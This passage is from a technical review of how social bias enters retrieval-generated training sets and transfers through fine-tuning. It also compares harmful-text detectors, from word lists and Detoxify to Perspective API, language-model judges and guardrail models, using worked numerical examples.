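ReGen's consistency filter can make the imbalance worse. If the classifier that checks the labels already links the group to bad reviews, it will usually agree with a negative label on a passage that mentions the group, and it will more often disagree with a positive one. Suppose the filter keeps 95 percent of the "bad" passages that mention the group but only 60 percent of the "great" ones:

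| Passages that mention the group | Labeled "bad" | Labeled "great" | Ratio | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | 120 | 30 | 4.0 to 1 | 1.39 |
| Kept by the filter | 114 | 18 | 6.3 to 1 | 1.85 |

With $n$ for the number of passages retrieved and $r$ for the share kept, the log-odds after filtering are

$$\log\frac{n_{\text{bad}}\, r_{\text{bad}}}{n_{\text{great}}\, r_{\text{great}}} = \log\frac{n_{\text{bad}}}{n_{\text{great}}} + \log\frac{r_{\text{bad}}}{r_{\text{great}}} = 1.39 + 0.46 = 1.85.$$

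The filter's contribution of 0.46 depends only on how differently it treats the two labels. It would be the same if retrieval had been perfectly balanced, so a biased filter can create a link that did not exist before filtering. The classifier now gives the mildly favorable review a 68 percent probability of being negative.

A filter without this bias could have the opposite effect. Perhaps half of the 120 "bad" passages are neutral news items that the retriever picked up because of the group's name. A filter that removed those 60 and kept 29 of the 30 "great" passages would lower the ratio to about 2 to 1. The outcome therefore depends on the filtering model. In ReGen's first round, that model is pretrained but not fine-tuned for the task, so bias from the encoder can enter the training set at this step.

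### Feedback between retrieval rounds

In later rounds, the surviving passages become part of the search queries. A complaint that mentions the nationality of a restaurant's owner tends to retrieve other texts that mention the same nationality, and all of them receive the negative label. The first round's classifier then filters these texts, applying whatever link it has learned between the nationality and the negative label.

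How much this adds depends on how much of the imbalance among the queries carries over to the passages they retrieve. The table continues the invented example under two assumptions. In both rows, the filter still keeps 95 and 60 percent of the passages that mention the group, and 95 percent of all the others. In the first row, the passages retrieved by each new search have exactly the same ratio as its queries. In the second, 30 percent of the passages retrieved by a query that mentions the group also mention it, while all other queries retrieve passages that mention the group at the original rates of 4 percent for "bad" and 1 percent for "great".

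| Ratio after filtering | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imbalance carries over fully | 6.3 to 1 | 10.0 to 1 | 15.9 to 1 |
| Imbalance carries over slightly | 6.3 to 1 | 6.7 to 1 | 6.9 to 1 |

In the second case the ratio levels off, because most queries do not mention the group and keep pulling the results back toward the original rates. Runaway growth is possible but far from certain. It would be more likely for a group whose name strongly affects the retriever's vectors, or if the filter became stricter with favorable mentions as the classifier learned from each round. The regular-expression method searches only once, so its filter could cause the one-time increase but not the feedback.

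Yu and colleagues did not measure this effect. They found that accuracy rose from round to round, but they did not count how often identity terms appeared in each class. A developer could easily count these terms before and after every filter. Stopping early would limit any feedback but would also lower accuracy somewhat. Yu and colleagues saw no significant gain from going beyond three rounds, so there is little reason to do so.

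### The bias transfer hypothesis

If the encoder were the main source of bias, cleaning the selected training set would achieve little. The bias transfer hypothesis is the idea that social biases learned in pretraining carry over into harmful behavior after fine-tuning. The survey *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reports that biases tend to propagate when a developer fine-tunes a model. It takes the term from *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022), whose experiments gave the hypothesis much less support than the survey does.

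Steed and colleagues used RoBERTa-base, the same encoder as ReGen, on two tasks. The first was to identify which of 28 occupations a person had from their online biography. The more than 400,000 biographies came from Common Crawl, with the pronouns removed from the text but recorded separately. For each occupation, they divided the classifier's true positive rate on she/her biographies by its rate on he/him biographies. The second task was to detect toxic comments among nearly 130,000 from Wikipedia's discussion pages. For each of 50 identity terms, they compared the false positive rate on comments containing the term with the overall rate.

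They also measured the encoder's bias before fine-tuning, which is usually called intrinsic bias. For occupations, they compared RoBERTa's probabilities for "she" and "he" in sentences such as "___ is a nurse". For identity terms, they had it complete sentences of the form "[identity] people are ___" and scored how negative the predicted words were.

They then changed the encoder before fine-tuning to see whether this would change the finished classifier's bias. In some versions, they added random noise to the word vectors. In others, they applied SentDebias, an algorithm that estimates which directions in the vectors encode a bias and subtracts them. The most drastic version started from random weights instead of pretrained ones.

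Bias in the finished occupation classifiers hardly changed. Even without any pretraining, the pattern of bias across occupations had a correlation of 0.93 with that of the ordinary model. SentDebias reduced the intrinsic bias, but at every strength the classifier remained 1.3 times as likely to recognize a surgeon from a he/him biography as from a she/her one. In the toxicity task, the correlation without pretraining was lower, at 0.64, and the median bias fell modestly, but the largest biases, such as the one against comments containing "gay", did not fall. The toxicity comparison is also harder to interpret, because the classifier's accuracy was 67.4 percent without pretraining, compared with 94.3 percent with pretraining.

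Intrinsic bias and the classifier's bias were nevertheless correlated in the ordinary model, at 0.43 for occupations and 0.59 for identity terms. Steed and colleagues suspected a common cause: the pretraining text and the fine-tuning data both came from the internet and reflected the same stereotypes. To separate the two influences, they fitted a regression. For occupation $y$, model version $m$ and test sentence $s$, it was

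$$\log B_{m,y} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 U_{m,y,s} + \beta_2\, \pi_y + f_s + c_m.$$

$B$ is the ratio of true positive rates, $U$ is the intrinsic bias, and $\pi$ is the share of she/her biographies for that occupation in the fine-tuning data. The last two terms allow for differences between test sentences and between versions of the model. For toxicity, the outcome is the bias in false positives, and $\pi$ is the share of an identity term's mentions that occur in toxic comments.

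| Task | Change in one factor | Associated change in the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Occupations | Intrinsic gap between "she" and "he" falls by 0.3 | True positive ratio rises 0.5% |
| Occupations | Share of she/her biographies rises by 10 points | True positive ratio rises 6.5% |
| Toxicity | Intrinsic negative sentiment rises by 0.1 | False positive rate rises 3.7% |
| Toxicity | Share of toxic mentions rises by 10 points | False positive rate rises 6.3% |

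The 0.3 in the first row is how much SentDebias reduced the bias for nurses, and the 0.1 in the third is one standard deviation. For occupations, the fine-tuning data clearly matters more, and the encoder's small effect even has the opposite sign from the hypothesized one. The toxicity result is less one-sided. The table's figures combine all the pretrained versions, including the deliberately damaged ones, but for the unmodified RoBERTa, which most developers use, the two regression coefficients were close, at 0.59 for intrinsic sentiment and 0.65 for toxic mentions. That regression also explained only about 30 percent of the variation in false positives.

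### Why balancing the training set did little

Because the fine-tuning data seemed so important, Steed and colleagues tried to correct it. They removed biographies until each occupation had the same number with each set of pronouns, but the pattern of bias afterwards still had a correlation of 0.94 with the original. For toxicity, they deleted the toxic comments that mentioned an identity term, and the correlation was 0.99. In another test, they deleted every comment that mentioned one, and the correlation was 0.93.

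Deleting every mention did work on a model without pretraining, where the correlation fell to 0.09. The pretrained model could associate a term with toxicity even when the fine-tuning data never mentioned it. It classified the single word "gay" as toxic, and Steed and colleagues suggest that it had learned this from pejorative uses on the web. A model that starts from random weights has no pretraining text to learn from, but a few mentions in its training data were enough to restore the bias.

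Balancing the biographies may instead have failed because the classifier can still use other words that go with gender. Including equal numbers of male and female nurses does not make their biographies alike. Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated much of the study with BERT, an older encoder, and balancing the pronouns again made almost no difference. They then deleted from the biographies the 75 frequent words whose vectors were closest to those of "he" or "she". This reduced the bias for every occupation in the ordinary pretrained model. Choosing the words by their scores along a gender direction in the vectors gave a similar reduction.

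According to the paper's abstract, even slight changes in how often words occur together significantly affect a pretrained model's bias. The experiments support this only for removing gender-related words, not for changing the proportions of the two groups.

### When the fine-tuning data is web text too

Steed and colleagues advise taking the most care over the quality of the fine-tuning data. In ReGen, software assembles that data from the web, so it receives less care than any other part of the process.

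The two sources of bias, the encoder's pretraining text and the passages selected for training, are also more alike than usual. ReGen's corpus contains Wikipedia and news articles, and encoders also learn from these kinds of text in pretraining. If that text describes a group unfavorably, the encoder learns the association in pretraining and the selected passages then reinforce it. Carefully chosen training data could have counteracted it.

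The deletion experiments bear on harm filters. Suppose the developer in the invented example removes all 132 surviving passages that mention the group. This removes the link between the group and bad reviews from the training set, but also anything that could correct a link RoBERTa already has. A filter that removes insults and keeps ordinary favorable and unfavorable mentions should do better, though this is an inference, because Steed and colleagues did not test a detector-based filter. The toxic comments in their experiments had been labeled by people.

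Weak labels could add further bias. Shin and colleagues found that a classifier's fairness gap can grow when weak labels replace true ones.

The amount of training data also differs. Steed and colleagues trained on 80 percent of each dataset, or more than 320,000 biographies and about 100,000 comments. A ReGen sentiment classifier trains on at most 6,000 passages. With so few examples, the encoder may keep more of what it learned in pretraining, and a larger share of the classifier's bias could come through the encoder.

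### Evidence that pretraining bias carries over

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain why a small dataset can leave an old bias in place. Consider a linear classifier with weights $w$. For a training example $x$ with label $y$, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla \ell = (\sigma(w \cdot x) - y)\,x,$$

where $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability. Every update is therefore a multiple of some training example. If each number in $x$ counts the occurrences of one word, the number for an absent word is zero, and the weight for that word doesn't change. A classifier that began with a strong negative weight for "Muslim" would keep it after fine-tuning on 6,000 reviews that never contain the word. RoBERTa's words share most of their parameters, so the argument applies only loosely, but it fits the failure of deleting mentions.

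Salman and colleagues tested the idea on images. They put a small yellow square on some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, a standard image collection, and trained a model on the collection. They then adapted the model to other tasks whose training images had no such square. When they added the square to test images, the adapted model made more mistakes than one whose original training data had been clean. This happened whether they retrained only the last layer or the whole network, though the effect was weaker when they retrained the whole network. Marking a small percentage of the original images was enough to produce the effect, and marking more did not reliably strengthen it.

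Biases from real photographs also persisted after fine-tuning. One model first learned from pictures in which dogs always appeared with people and cats never did. After it was fine-tuned on pictures without people, the presence of a person still affected its choice between dog and cat. Another model learned to associate men with old faces and women with young ones, and still did after fine-tuning on equal numbers of old and young women.

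These results conflict less with those of Steed and colleagues than they appear to. Most of the new datasets in the image experiments contained no information about the biased feature, so they could not change what the model had learned about it. The biographies and comments contained many gendered words and identity terms, and the biases in these texts could replace the encoder's.

Salman and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by adding the yellow square to random images in every class of the new dataset. This worked when they retrained the whole network, as is usual when fine-tuning RoBERTa, but not when they retrained only the last layer. For text, this suggests keeping mentions of a group and spreading them evenly across the classes. But Steed and colleagues did something similar with the biographies and saw almost no improvement. A likely explanation is that the yellow square is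 a single feature, so spreading it evenly removes the bias, while gender shows in dozens of words that remain unevenly distributed.

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021) provide evidence closer to text classification in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on one hate-speech dataset while penalizing it for relying on identity terms, then replaced its final layer and fine-tuned it on a different hate-speech dataset without the penalty. They tested the classifier on 25,000 New York Times sentences that mentioned groups but contained no hate speech. In one pairing of datasets, it wrongly flagged about 19 percent of them, compared with 23 percent for a model trained in the same two stages but never penalized. Penalizing the model directly on the second dataset reduced this to 16 percent.

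The two-stage procedure did not always help. For gender bias in deciding whom a pronoun refers to, it gave a worse result than simply fine-tuning on the final task. The study is also only indirect evidence about pretraining, because it shows that a correction can survive fine-tuning, not that the original bias does. To make the correction, Jin and colleagues trained the whole encoder on a similar task and against the same kind of error, whereas SentDebias altered general-purpose word vectors. Steed and colleagues consider the two studies compatible, since both show that fine-tuning can partly overwrite what a model learned in pretraining.

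### Political leaning in polite text

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, made four versions of RoBERTa by continuing its pretraining on left-leaning news, right-leaning news, left-leaning Reddit posts or right-leaning Reddit posts. They first used a classifier to remove potentially hateful text. After pretraining, they fine-tuned every version on the same labeled data with the same settings, so any differences between the versions had to come from the added text or from chance.

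The added text usually moved the model's score on a political questionnaire in the expected direction, though most of the shifts were small. The largest shift described in the paper came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which moved the model from 2.97 to −3.03 on a scale of social attitudes from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative).

The overall results for hate-speech detection were almost the same, with balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) between 88.3 and 88.8 percent. The differences were larger for hate speech aimed at particular groups:

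| Target of the hate speech | Left news | Right news | Left Reddit | Right Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.9 | 88.8 | 89.8 | 88.0 |
| Muslims | 90.0 | 88.7 | 89.9 | 89.3 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 | 88.9 | 90.0 | 88.4 |
| Christians | 87.8 | 89.6 | 87.7 | 87.7 |
| Men | 85.6 | 86.9 | 86.2 | 83.7 |
| White people | 86.2 | 86.4 | 85.1 | 86.9 |

The versions trained on left-leaning text did better on hate speech against the three minorities at the top. Right-leaning news gave better results for Christians and men, but right-leaning Reddit posts did not, and gave the worst result of all for men. Most of these gaps are between one and two points, and Feng and colleagues give no margins of error for individual groups. The effect in these results is therefore modest, and its direction varies by source and group.

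In misinformation detection, the left-leaning versions were also stricter with false claims from right-leaning outlets and more lenient with those from left-leaning ones, while the right-leaning versions did the reverse. Overall balanced accuracy fell from 88.8 percent for the original RoBERTa to 86.0 percent after training on right-leaning Reddit posts. When Feng and colleagues combined the partisan models for hate-speech detection, balanced accuracy rose to 90.2 percent, compared with 88.8 percent for the best single model, which is further evidence that the models were making different mistakes.

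Feng and colleagues' study is the most relevant of these to the choice of filter, because the added text had already been filtered for harm. Even with hateful passages removed, news and forum posts affected how well the classifier worked for different groups. The study is also relevant to ReGen's retriever, which was trained partly on news. However, the retriever was trained differently and the study tested only classifiers, so it does not establish whether the political slant of a news corpus changes what such a retriever finds.

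### Why prompting gives different results

The strongest correlations between intrinsic bias and later behavior come from models that have not been fine-tuned for the task. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz et al., 2025), a study from Apple, tested Llama, Falcon and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each model had to decide which of two people, identified by occupation, a pronoun referred to. For each of 40 occupations, the study measured how much more often the model chose it when the pronoun was male than when it was female. It did this first using the probabilities the model gave to possible continuations, then by asking the question as a multiple-choice prompt.

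The two sets of results correlated at 0.94 or higher in every model. In a separate question-answering test, the correlations were at least 0.98 for age and 0.69 for religion, but as low as 0.42 for nationality. A high correlation means that the same occupations or groups remain at a disadvantage, though the size of the disadvantage can change. In Llama 3 70B, prompting cut the average bias from 22 to 10 percent without changing the pattern much.

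*Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024), an earlier paper on the same question, contrasts this with six fine-tuning studies that it describes as finding no correlation. That description is inaccurate for the study by Steed and colleagues, who found moderate correlations and attributed most of them to the fine-tuning data. The difference from the fine-tuning results still needs explaining.

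The main reason is that prompting leaves the model's weights unchanged, while fine-tuning alters them and adds a second dataset, which may have a different bias. Sivakumar and colleagues also used the same measure before and after, whereas earlier studies often compared two unrelated ones, such as the probability of a pronoun and the error rate of a classifier. A weak correlation between those may show only that they measure different things. The models also differed, since Llama and similar models predict the next word and are far larger than RoBERTa.

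Part of the high correlation follows from the design. The same model answered questions about the same sentences in two formats, so similar answers are expected. Sivakumar and colleagues point out that they found a correlation but did not establish a cause.

Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, tested causation more directly by changing the models. They trained three language models to give "women" and "men" nearly equal probability as answers to questions such as who often has difficulty repaying a loan. They then fine-tuned these models to classify credit, employment and income data, and also used the models' internal representations as input to another classifier. The classifiers became fairer in most settings without a significant loss of predictive performance.

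This is the opposite of what Steed and colleagues found with SentDebias, and fine-tuning alone cannot explain the difference because both studies included it. Arzaghi and colleagues targeted associations close to the final task, such as the one between gender and loan repayment. They addressed only gender, and their data consisted of records about individuals instead of free text. Changing the encoder can therefore help in some cases, but a developer cannot assume that a general debiasing step will make a particular text classifier fairer.

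### When a language model supplies the labels

The results on prompting matter most for newer methods in which a large teacher model labels text for a small student. The teacher works from a prompt, so its biases probably affect the labels with little to counteract them. The student then fine-tunes on the selected examples and their labels, so the teacher's bias reaches it even if the student's encoder is unbiased.

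Suppose the teacher labels 1,000 favorable and 1,000 unfavorable reviews that mention a group, and it wrongly labels 10 percent of the favorable ones as negative and 2 percent of the unfavorable ones as positive. The training set then has 1,080 negative and 920 positive reviews, a ratio of 1.2 to 1. This is a much weaker link than the 4 to 1 that retrieval produced in the earlier example, because the teacher labeled a balanced set of texts and did not choose them. The student may still copy the teacher's specific mistakes, such as treating faint praise as criticism when the group appears. Testing the teacher on pairs of texts that differ only in the identity term would reveal such mistakes before training.

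## Detecting harmful text with word lists, classifiers and language models

A developer who wants to clean the selected training set needs a detector to find the harmful passages. Detectors range from lists of banned words to language models with billions of parameters. They differ in cost and in the mistakes they make, and most of them look for abusive language, which is only part of what can bias a classifier. Three invented sentences help to compare them:

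- From a news report: The councilman apologized for calling two neighbors "dykes."
- From a restaurant review: The waiter was surprisingly well-spoken for an immigrant.
- From a product review: This damn kettle broke in a week, and the idiots who designed it should be ashamed.

Someone building a news or sentiment classifier would want to keep the news report, which quotes a slur without endorsing it, and the kettle review, which is rude but insults no social group. They would want to filter out the remark about the waiter, which is polite but rests on a stereotype.

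### Word lists and blocked sites

A word list flags any text that contains a listed term. Lists take little computation, and anyone can see why a text matched. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open corpus of three trillion tokens, reports that its software applied C4's cleaning rules in 122 processor hours per terabyte. At that rate, a collection the size of RealNews (120 gigabytes) would take one processor core about 15 hours.

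The words a list catches depend on who compiled it and why. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran two lists on Common Crawl sentences that named people. C4's list mostly matched sexual words such as "sex", "porn" and "nude". The other list, a refined version of the Hatebase collection of slurs, most often matched "slave", "married to", "blacks", "dykes" and "of white". It would flag a wedding announcement for "married to" and a report on Dutch flood defenses for "dykes". Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, had a similar problem with a set of historical newspapers, where "bitch" always referred to a dog or another animal.

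Word lists also miss hostility expressed in ordinary words. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) checked C4 with a word list and with a classifier trained on 200,000 examples from Wikipedia and Twitter. The list flagged 0.01 percent of the documents and the classifier 5.75 percent. C4's developers had already removed pages with banned words, so there was little left for another list to match. The classifier's figure is probably too high, because a document counted as toxic if the classifier flagged any one of its sentences.

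A list of blocked sites filters pages only by their web address. Arnett and colleagues write that such lists may reduce pornography but do not directly address other toxic text. They are even less useful for ReGen's reviews and encyclopedia articles. Each collection comes from a single site, so blocking by site could only keep or remove the whole collection.

### Small classifiers trained on labeled comments

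A trained classifier weighs all the words in a text together. Many current classifiers were trained on online comments that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, released for public competitions. People had labeled the comments for obscenity, threats, insults and identity-based hatred.

Dolma's developers used some of these comments to train two fastText models, one for hate and one for sexual or otherwise "not safe for work" text. FastText averages the vectors of a text's words and applies a linear classifier to the result. This makes it fast enough to run on ordinary processors, but it loses most of the word order. The developers ran both models on every sentence of the web pages and deleted those that scored above a threshold. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) audited seven detectors and found that Dolma's flagged a harmless sentence about examining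 a wart, perhaps because the sentence mentions blood clots and scraping skin.

Detoxify, a free family of larger neural classifiers, was also trained on Jigsaw's comments and gives separate scores for categories such as threat, insult and identity attack. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) quotes a warning from Detoxify's documentation that profanity counts as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author", so the kettle review would probably get a high score. *DataComp* (2023), a collection of images with captions, discarded every caption that scored above 0.1 in any of Detoxify's categories. Some offensive captions still got through, and a lower threshold would have removed many more harmless ones.

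HateBERT is a version of BERT that its developers trained further on posts from Reddit communities banned for abusive content. It needs fine-tuning on labeled examples before it can classify text. At its default threshold, it flagged very little web text. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues examined sentences mentioning men that at least one of four filters had flagged, and found that HateBERT flagged 0.1 percent of them, while Dolma's detector flagged 23.5 percent.

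These classifiers can also fail when the text is unlike the comments they learned from. Arnett and colleagues tried a toxicity classifier built for modern web text on historical documents. It tended to give higher scores to passages with many capital letters, and it seemed too sensitive to words such as "fear" and "army", which are common in news reports.

Arnett and colleagues built their own classifier, Celadon, to detect bias as well as violent language. To make its training data, they had Llama 3.1 rate two million passages from old books and newspapers. Each passage got a score from 0 to 3 for violence and for bias concerning race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability. A passage that mentions a stereotype objectively gets a 0. One that implies a biased belief gets a 1, one that states it clearly but without aggression gets a 2, and one that promotes hatred gets a 3.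 The people who rated the reference examples ignored slurs, so that offensive words alone would not raise a score. Arnett and colleagues then trained a small encoder, DeBERTa-v3-small, on about 640,000 of Llama's ratings.

By these definitions, the councilman's apology should get a 0 and the remark about the waiter a 1 or 2. The remark would still stay in the corpus under Arnett and colleagues' rule. Because they wanted to preserve scarce historical text, they took no action when the five scores added up to 3 or less, unless a single category scored 3. A developer worried about polite bias would have to act on a 1 or 2 in any one category.

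For disability, Celadon agreed with Llama's rating 98.5 percent of the time, but about 98 percent of the training passages had a score of 0, so a model that always answered 0 would have done almost as well. Celadon's weighted accuracy, which allows for this imbalance, was 70 percent. Both figures measure agreement with Llama, and the human reference set contained only 15 passages.

### Perspective API

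Perspective API has been the standard toxicity detector for most of the past decade. Developers send this web service a short text and receive a score between 0 and 1 for toxicity, along with scores for narrower attributes such as threat and identity attack. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it, including 29 that use it to filter pretraining data.

Perspective will run until December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access in February, so new projects cannot adopt it. Existing users need a replacement, and Jigsaw will not directly help them move to one. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which developers can use to compare a replacement with it.

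The service was never well suited to scoring a whole corpus. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) limited its requests to 60 per minute, close to the free quota. Scoring ReGen's 16 million documents at that rate would take six months, though Jigsaw granted larger quotas on request.

Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit that Hartmann and colleagues say is missing from the documentation. A slur in the fourth paragraph of a news article would not affect its score. Mendu and colleagues avoided this problem by splitting articles into 500-character pieces, but an audit that submitted longer texts may have scored only their openings.

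Results also depended on when the text was scored, because Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing version numbers. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to nontoxic and only 232 changed from nontoxic to toxic. The number of prompts classified as toxic fell by 49 percent.

The score is easy to mistake for the probability that a text is toxic. Jigsaw normalized it on a dataset that was half toxic. Suppose that a score of 0.8 means an 80 percent chance of toxicity in such a dataset, or odds of 4 to 1. In a corpus where 2 percent of the texts are toxic, the odds for a text with the same score are

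$$\frac{0.8}{0.2} \times \frac{0.02}{0.98} \approx 0.08,$$

which is a probability of about 8 percent.

Hartmann and colleagues cite studies in which Perspective flagged people who were arguing against hate speech and missed hostility that a reader needs background knowledge to recognize. It scored one abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. But it did better than academic hate-speech models in realistic tests, so there is no obviously better classifier to switch to after its closure.

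### Self-diagnosis

A developer can also ask a language model whether a text is harmful. Schick and colleagues tested an early version of this, which they called self-diagnosis, on models that had received no training for the task. They put the text in quotation marks, followed it with a question such as "Does the above text contain a threat?" and ended the prompt with the word "Answer:". A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next, and they compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". For a text $x$, an attribute $y$ and the complete prompt $\text{sdg}(x,y)$, the estimated probability that the text has the attribute is

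$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p_M(\text{Yes} \mid \text{sdg}(x,y))}{p_M(\text{Yes} \mid \text{sdg}(x,y)) + p_M(\text{No} \mid \text{sdg}(x,y))},$$

where $p_M$ is the probability given by model $M$. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.06 and "No" 0.02, the result is 0.06/0.08 = 0.75. The remaining 0.92 belongs to words that do not answer the question, and the formula leaves it out.

Schick and colleagues used six attributes from Perspective: toxicity, severe toxicity, sexually explicit language, threats, profanity and identity attacks. For each attribute, they took the 10,000 sentences written by GPT-2 with the highest Perspective scores and the 10,000 with the lowest. They counted a sentence as having the attribute if Perspective's probability for it was above 50 percent. They used 2,000 other examples to choose a threshold for each model's answers.

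Larger models did much better. The smallest version of GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, was no better than chance on any attribute. GPT2-XL, with 1.5 billion, averaged 72.7 percent accuracy, and the largest T5 model, with 11 billion, averaged 87.3 percent. The correlations with Perspective's scores were 0.51 for GPT2-XL and 0.74 for T5.

These figures measure agreement with Perspective, whose labels often differ from human judgments. Schick and colleagues cite a correlation of only 0.65 between Perspective's toxicity scores and human ratings in a small sample. In their separate test with crowd workers, Perspective reported the six attributes about twice as often as people did. The main test could therefore count a model's correct answer as an error where Perspective was wrong.

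The test was also easier than filtering a corpus, because it used the sentences with the most extreme scores. Even if T5 kept the same accuracy on both toxic and harmless text, about seven of every eight passages it flagged would be harmless in a corpus where 2 percent of passages are toxic.

The wording of the prompt also affected performance. Leaving out "Question:" and "Answer:" made almost every model perform much worse, while removing the quotation marks did little harm. When the prompt used the term "toxic language" without defining it, the smaller models performed no better than chance.

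### Why self-debiasing does not clean a corpus

The second half of the same paper is about self-debiasing, which changes what a model writes. The model predicts the next word twice, once from the ordinary text $x$ and once after an added introduction stating that the text contains the unwanted attribute. That second prompt is $\text{sdb}(x,y)$. For each possible next word $w$, the difference is

$$\Delta(w,x,y) = p_M(w \mid x) - p_M(w \mid \text{sdb}(x,y)).$$

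A negative difference $\Delta$ means that the introduction made the word more likely, which suggests that the word is undesirable. Self-debiasing multiplies that word's ordinary probability by $e^{\lambda\Delta}$, leaves the other words' probabilities unchanged, and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. If a slur has a probability of 0.10 normally and 0.14 after the introduction, $\Delta$ is −0.04. With $\lambda = 50$, the multiplier is $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14, so the slur's weight falls from 0.10 to 0.014 before rescaling.

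On prompts that tend to produce toxic text, this reduced the average rate of the six attributes in GPT2-XL's output from 39.4 to 20.8 percent, as scored by Perspective. With $\lambda = 100$ the rate fell to 17.6 percent, but the model became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

Self-debiasing does not remove passages from a corpus, so only self-diagnosis could serve the purpose for which Yu and colleagues cite the paper. Self-debiasing also has no direct use in ReGen's finished classifier, which outputs a class instead of text, but it would suit a method in which a language model writes the training examples.

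### Language models as judges

Current language models follow instructions well enough to return a label, so a developer can describe what counts as harmful and ask the model whether a text fits that description. People often call this using a model "as a judge". The method developed directly from self-diagnosis, and a developer who wants a score can still compare the probabilities of two answers.

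Becker and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and several existing detectors on HateBench, a set of texts about 34 identity groups, written by language models and labeled by people as hateful or not. They chose the threshold that gave each existing detector its highest F1 score, so the detectors' results are somewhat inflated. They then ran the detectors, but not GPT-5-mini, on social media posts written by people.

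| Detector | F1, text by language models | F1, text by people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 0.865 | not tested |
| TweetHate, a classifier for tweets | 0.844 | 0.663 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.838 | 0.520 |
| Perspective API | 0.819 | 0.484 |
| Detoxify, "unbiased" version | 0.811 | 0.593 |
| Detoxify, original version | 0.802 | 0.581 |

The second column is more relevant to web text, and every score in it is poor. The judge's small lead in the first column does little to justify running such a large model. The original HateBench study reported practically the same score, 0.864, for TweetHate, which is a far smaller model.

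GPT-5-mini labeled 748 harmless texts as hateful and 270 hateful texts as harmless. Its F1 score was 0.959 for texts about Christians but 0.754 for texts about Asian people and 0.761 for texts about Black people, so a good overall score can hide weak results for particular groups. Its labels differed from people's most often on texts from OPT, an older model, where 29 percent did not match. Some of the smaller models in the study produced rambling or nonsensical answers, which suggests that messy web pages may also be hard to judge.

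The best evidence for web pages is still the test by Mendu and colleagues, in which GPT-4o missed about two in five toxic pages involving hate and violence. Larger and newer models may well do better than GPT-4o or GPT-5-mini. A developer can check by comparing a model's labels with human labels on a few hundred passages from the corpus to be filtered.

Changes to a hosted model can cause the same problems as changes to Perspective did. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but by default it always uses the latest model. Becker and colleagues avoided this by requesting a dated version. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that researchers use models with downloadable weights and clear version numbers, and publish the prompts they give to a judge model.

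### Guardrail models

A guardrail model is a language model trained to check what users ask a chatbot and what it answers. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues tested three such models, each with about 8 billion parameters, on ordinary Common Crawl sentences. Meta's Llama Guard 3 has 14 risk categories based on the company's usage policy, and MD-Judge has 66. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard can also label a text "controversial", which the researchers counted as unsafe in their main comparisons.

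Such policies are poorly suited to filtering training data. On sentences that none of the four filters had flagged, 35 percent of Llama Guard's warnings concerned intellectual property and 34 percent privacy. For Qwen3Guard, 23 percent concerned politically sensitive topics. A developer who removed everything Qwen3Guard flagged could lose a good part of the examples for the "politics" class in a news classifier. All three models flagged a sentence accusing the Democratic Party of using asylum to bring in foreigners and win votes. The researchers list it among the passages that annotators wanted to keep for their political viewpoint.

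A developer can reduce the problem by acting only on the relevant categories. Some guardrail models also accept a written policy, so the developer can replace the categories with a definition suited to the corpus. Hartmann and colleagues consider this an improvement over a fixed classifier but point out that the result then depends on who writes the policy.

### How far detectors agree

Cohen's kappa measures how far two detectors agree beyond chance. If $p_o$ is the share of passages on which they agree and $p_e$ the share on which they would agree by chance, then

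$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Suppose two detectors each flag 200 of 10,000 sentences, with 50 in common. They agree on 97 percent of the sentences, but chance alone would give $0.02^2 + 0.98^2$, or 96.1 percent agreement, so kappa is only 0.23.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues calculated kappa for every pair of their seven detectors on 308,308 sentences. The table gives some of the highest values:

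| | Llama Guard | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Llama Guard | | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| MD-Judge | | | 0.60 |

The Hatebase list, Dolma's detector and HateBERT agreed only weakly with all three guardrail models. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed better with a list of sexual words than with Llama Guard. The researchers take this as a sign that guardrail decisions are closely tied to particular words, but the correlation could also arise because all of these detectors were finding the same sexual content.

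Detectors trained on similar comments can differ just as much. On one set of Common Crawl sentences, Stranisci and Hardmeier found that Perspective flagged 459, profanity-check flagged 2,155, and Dolma's fastText model flagged 2,649. Profanity-check flagged 90 percent of the sentences that Perspective did, and fastText flagged 77 percent of them. But profanity-check flagged only 35.8 percent of the sentences that fastText did, so switching between those two would change most of what a filter removes.

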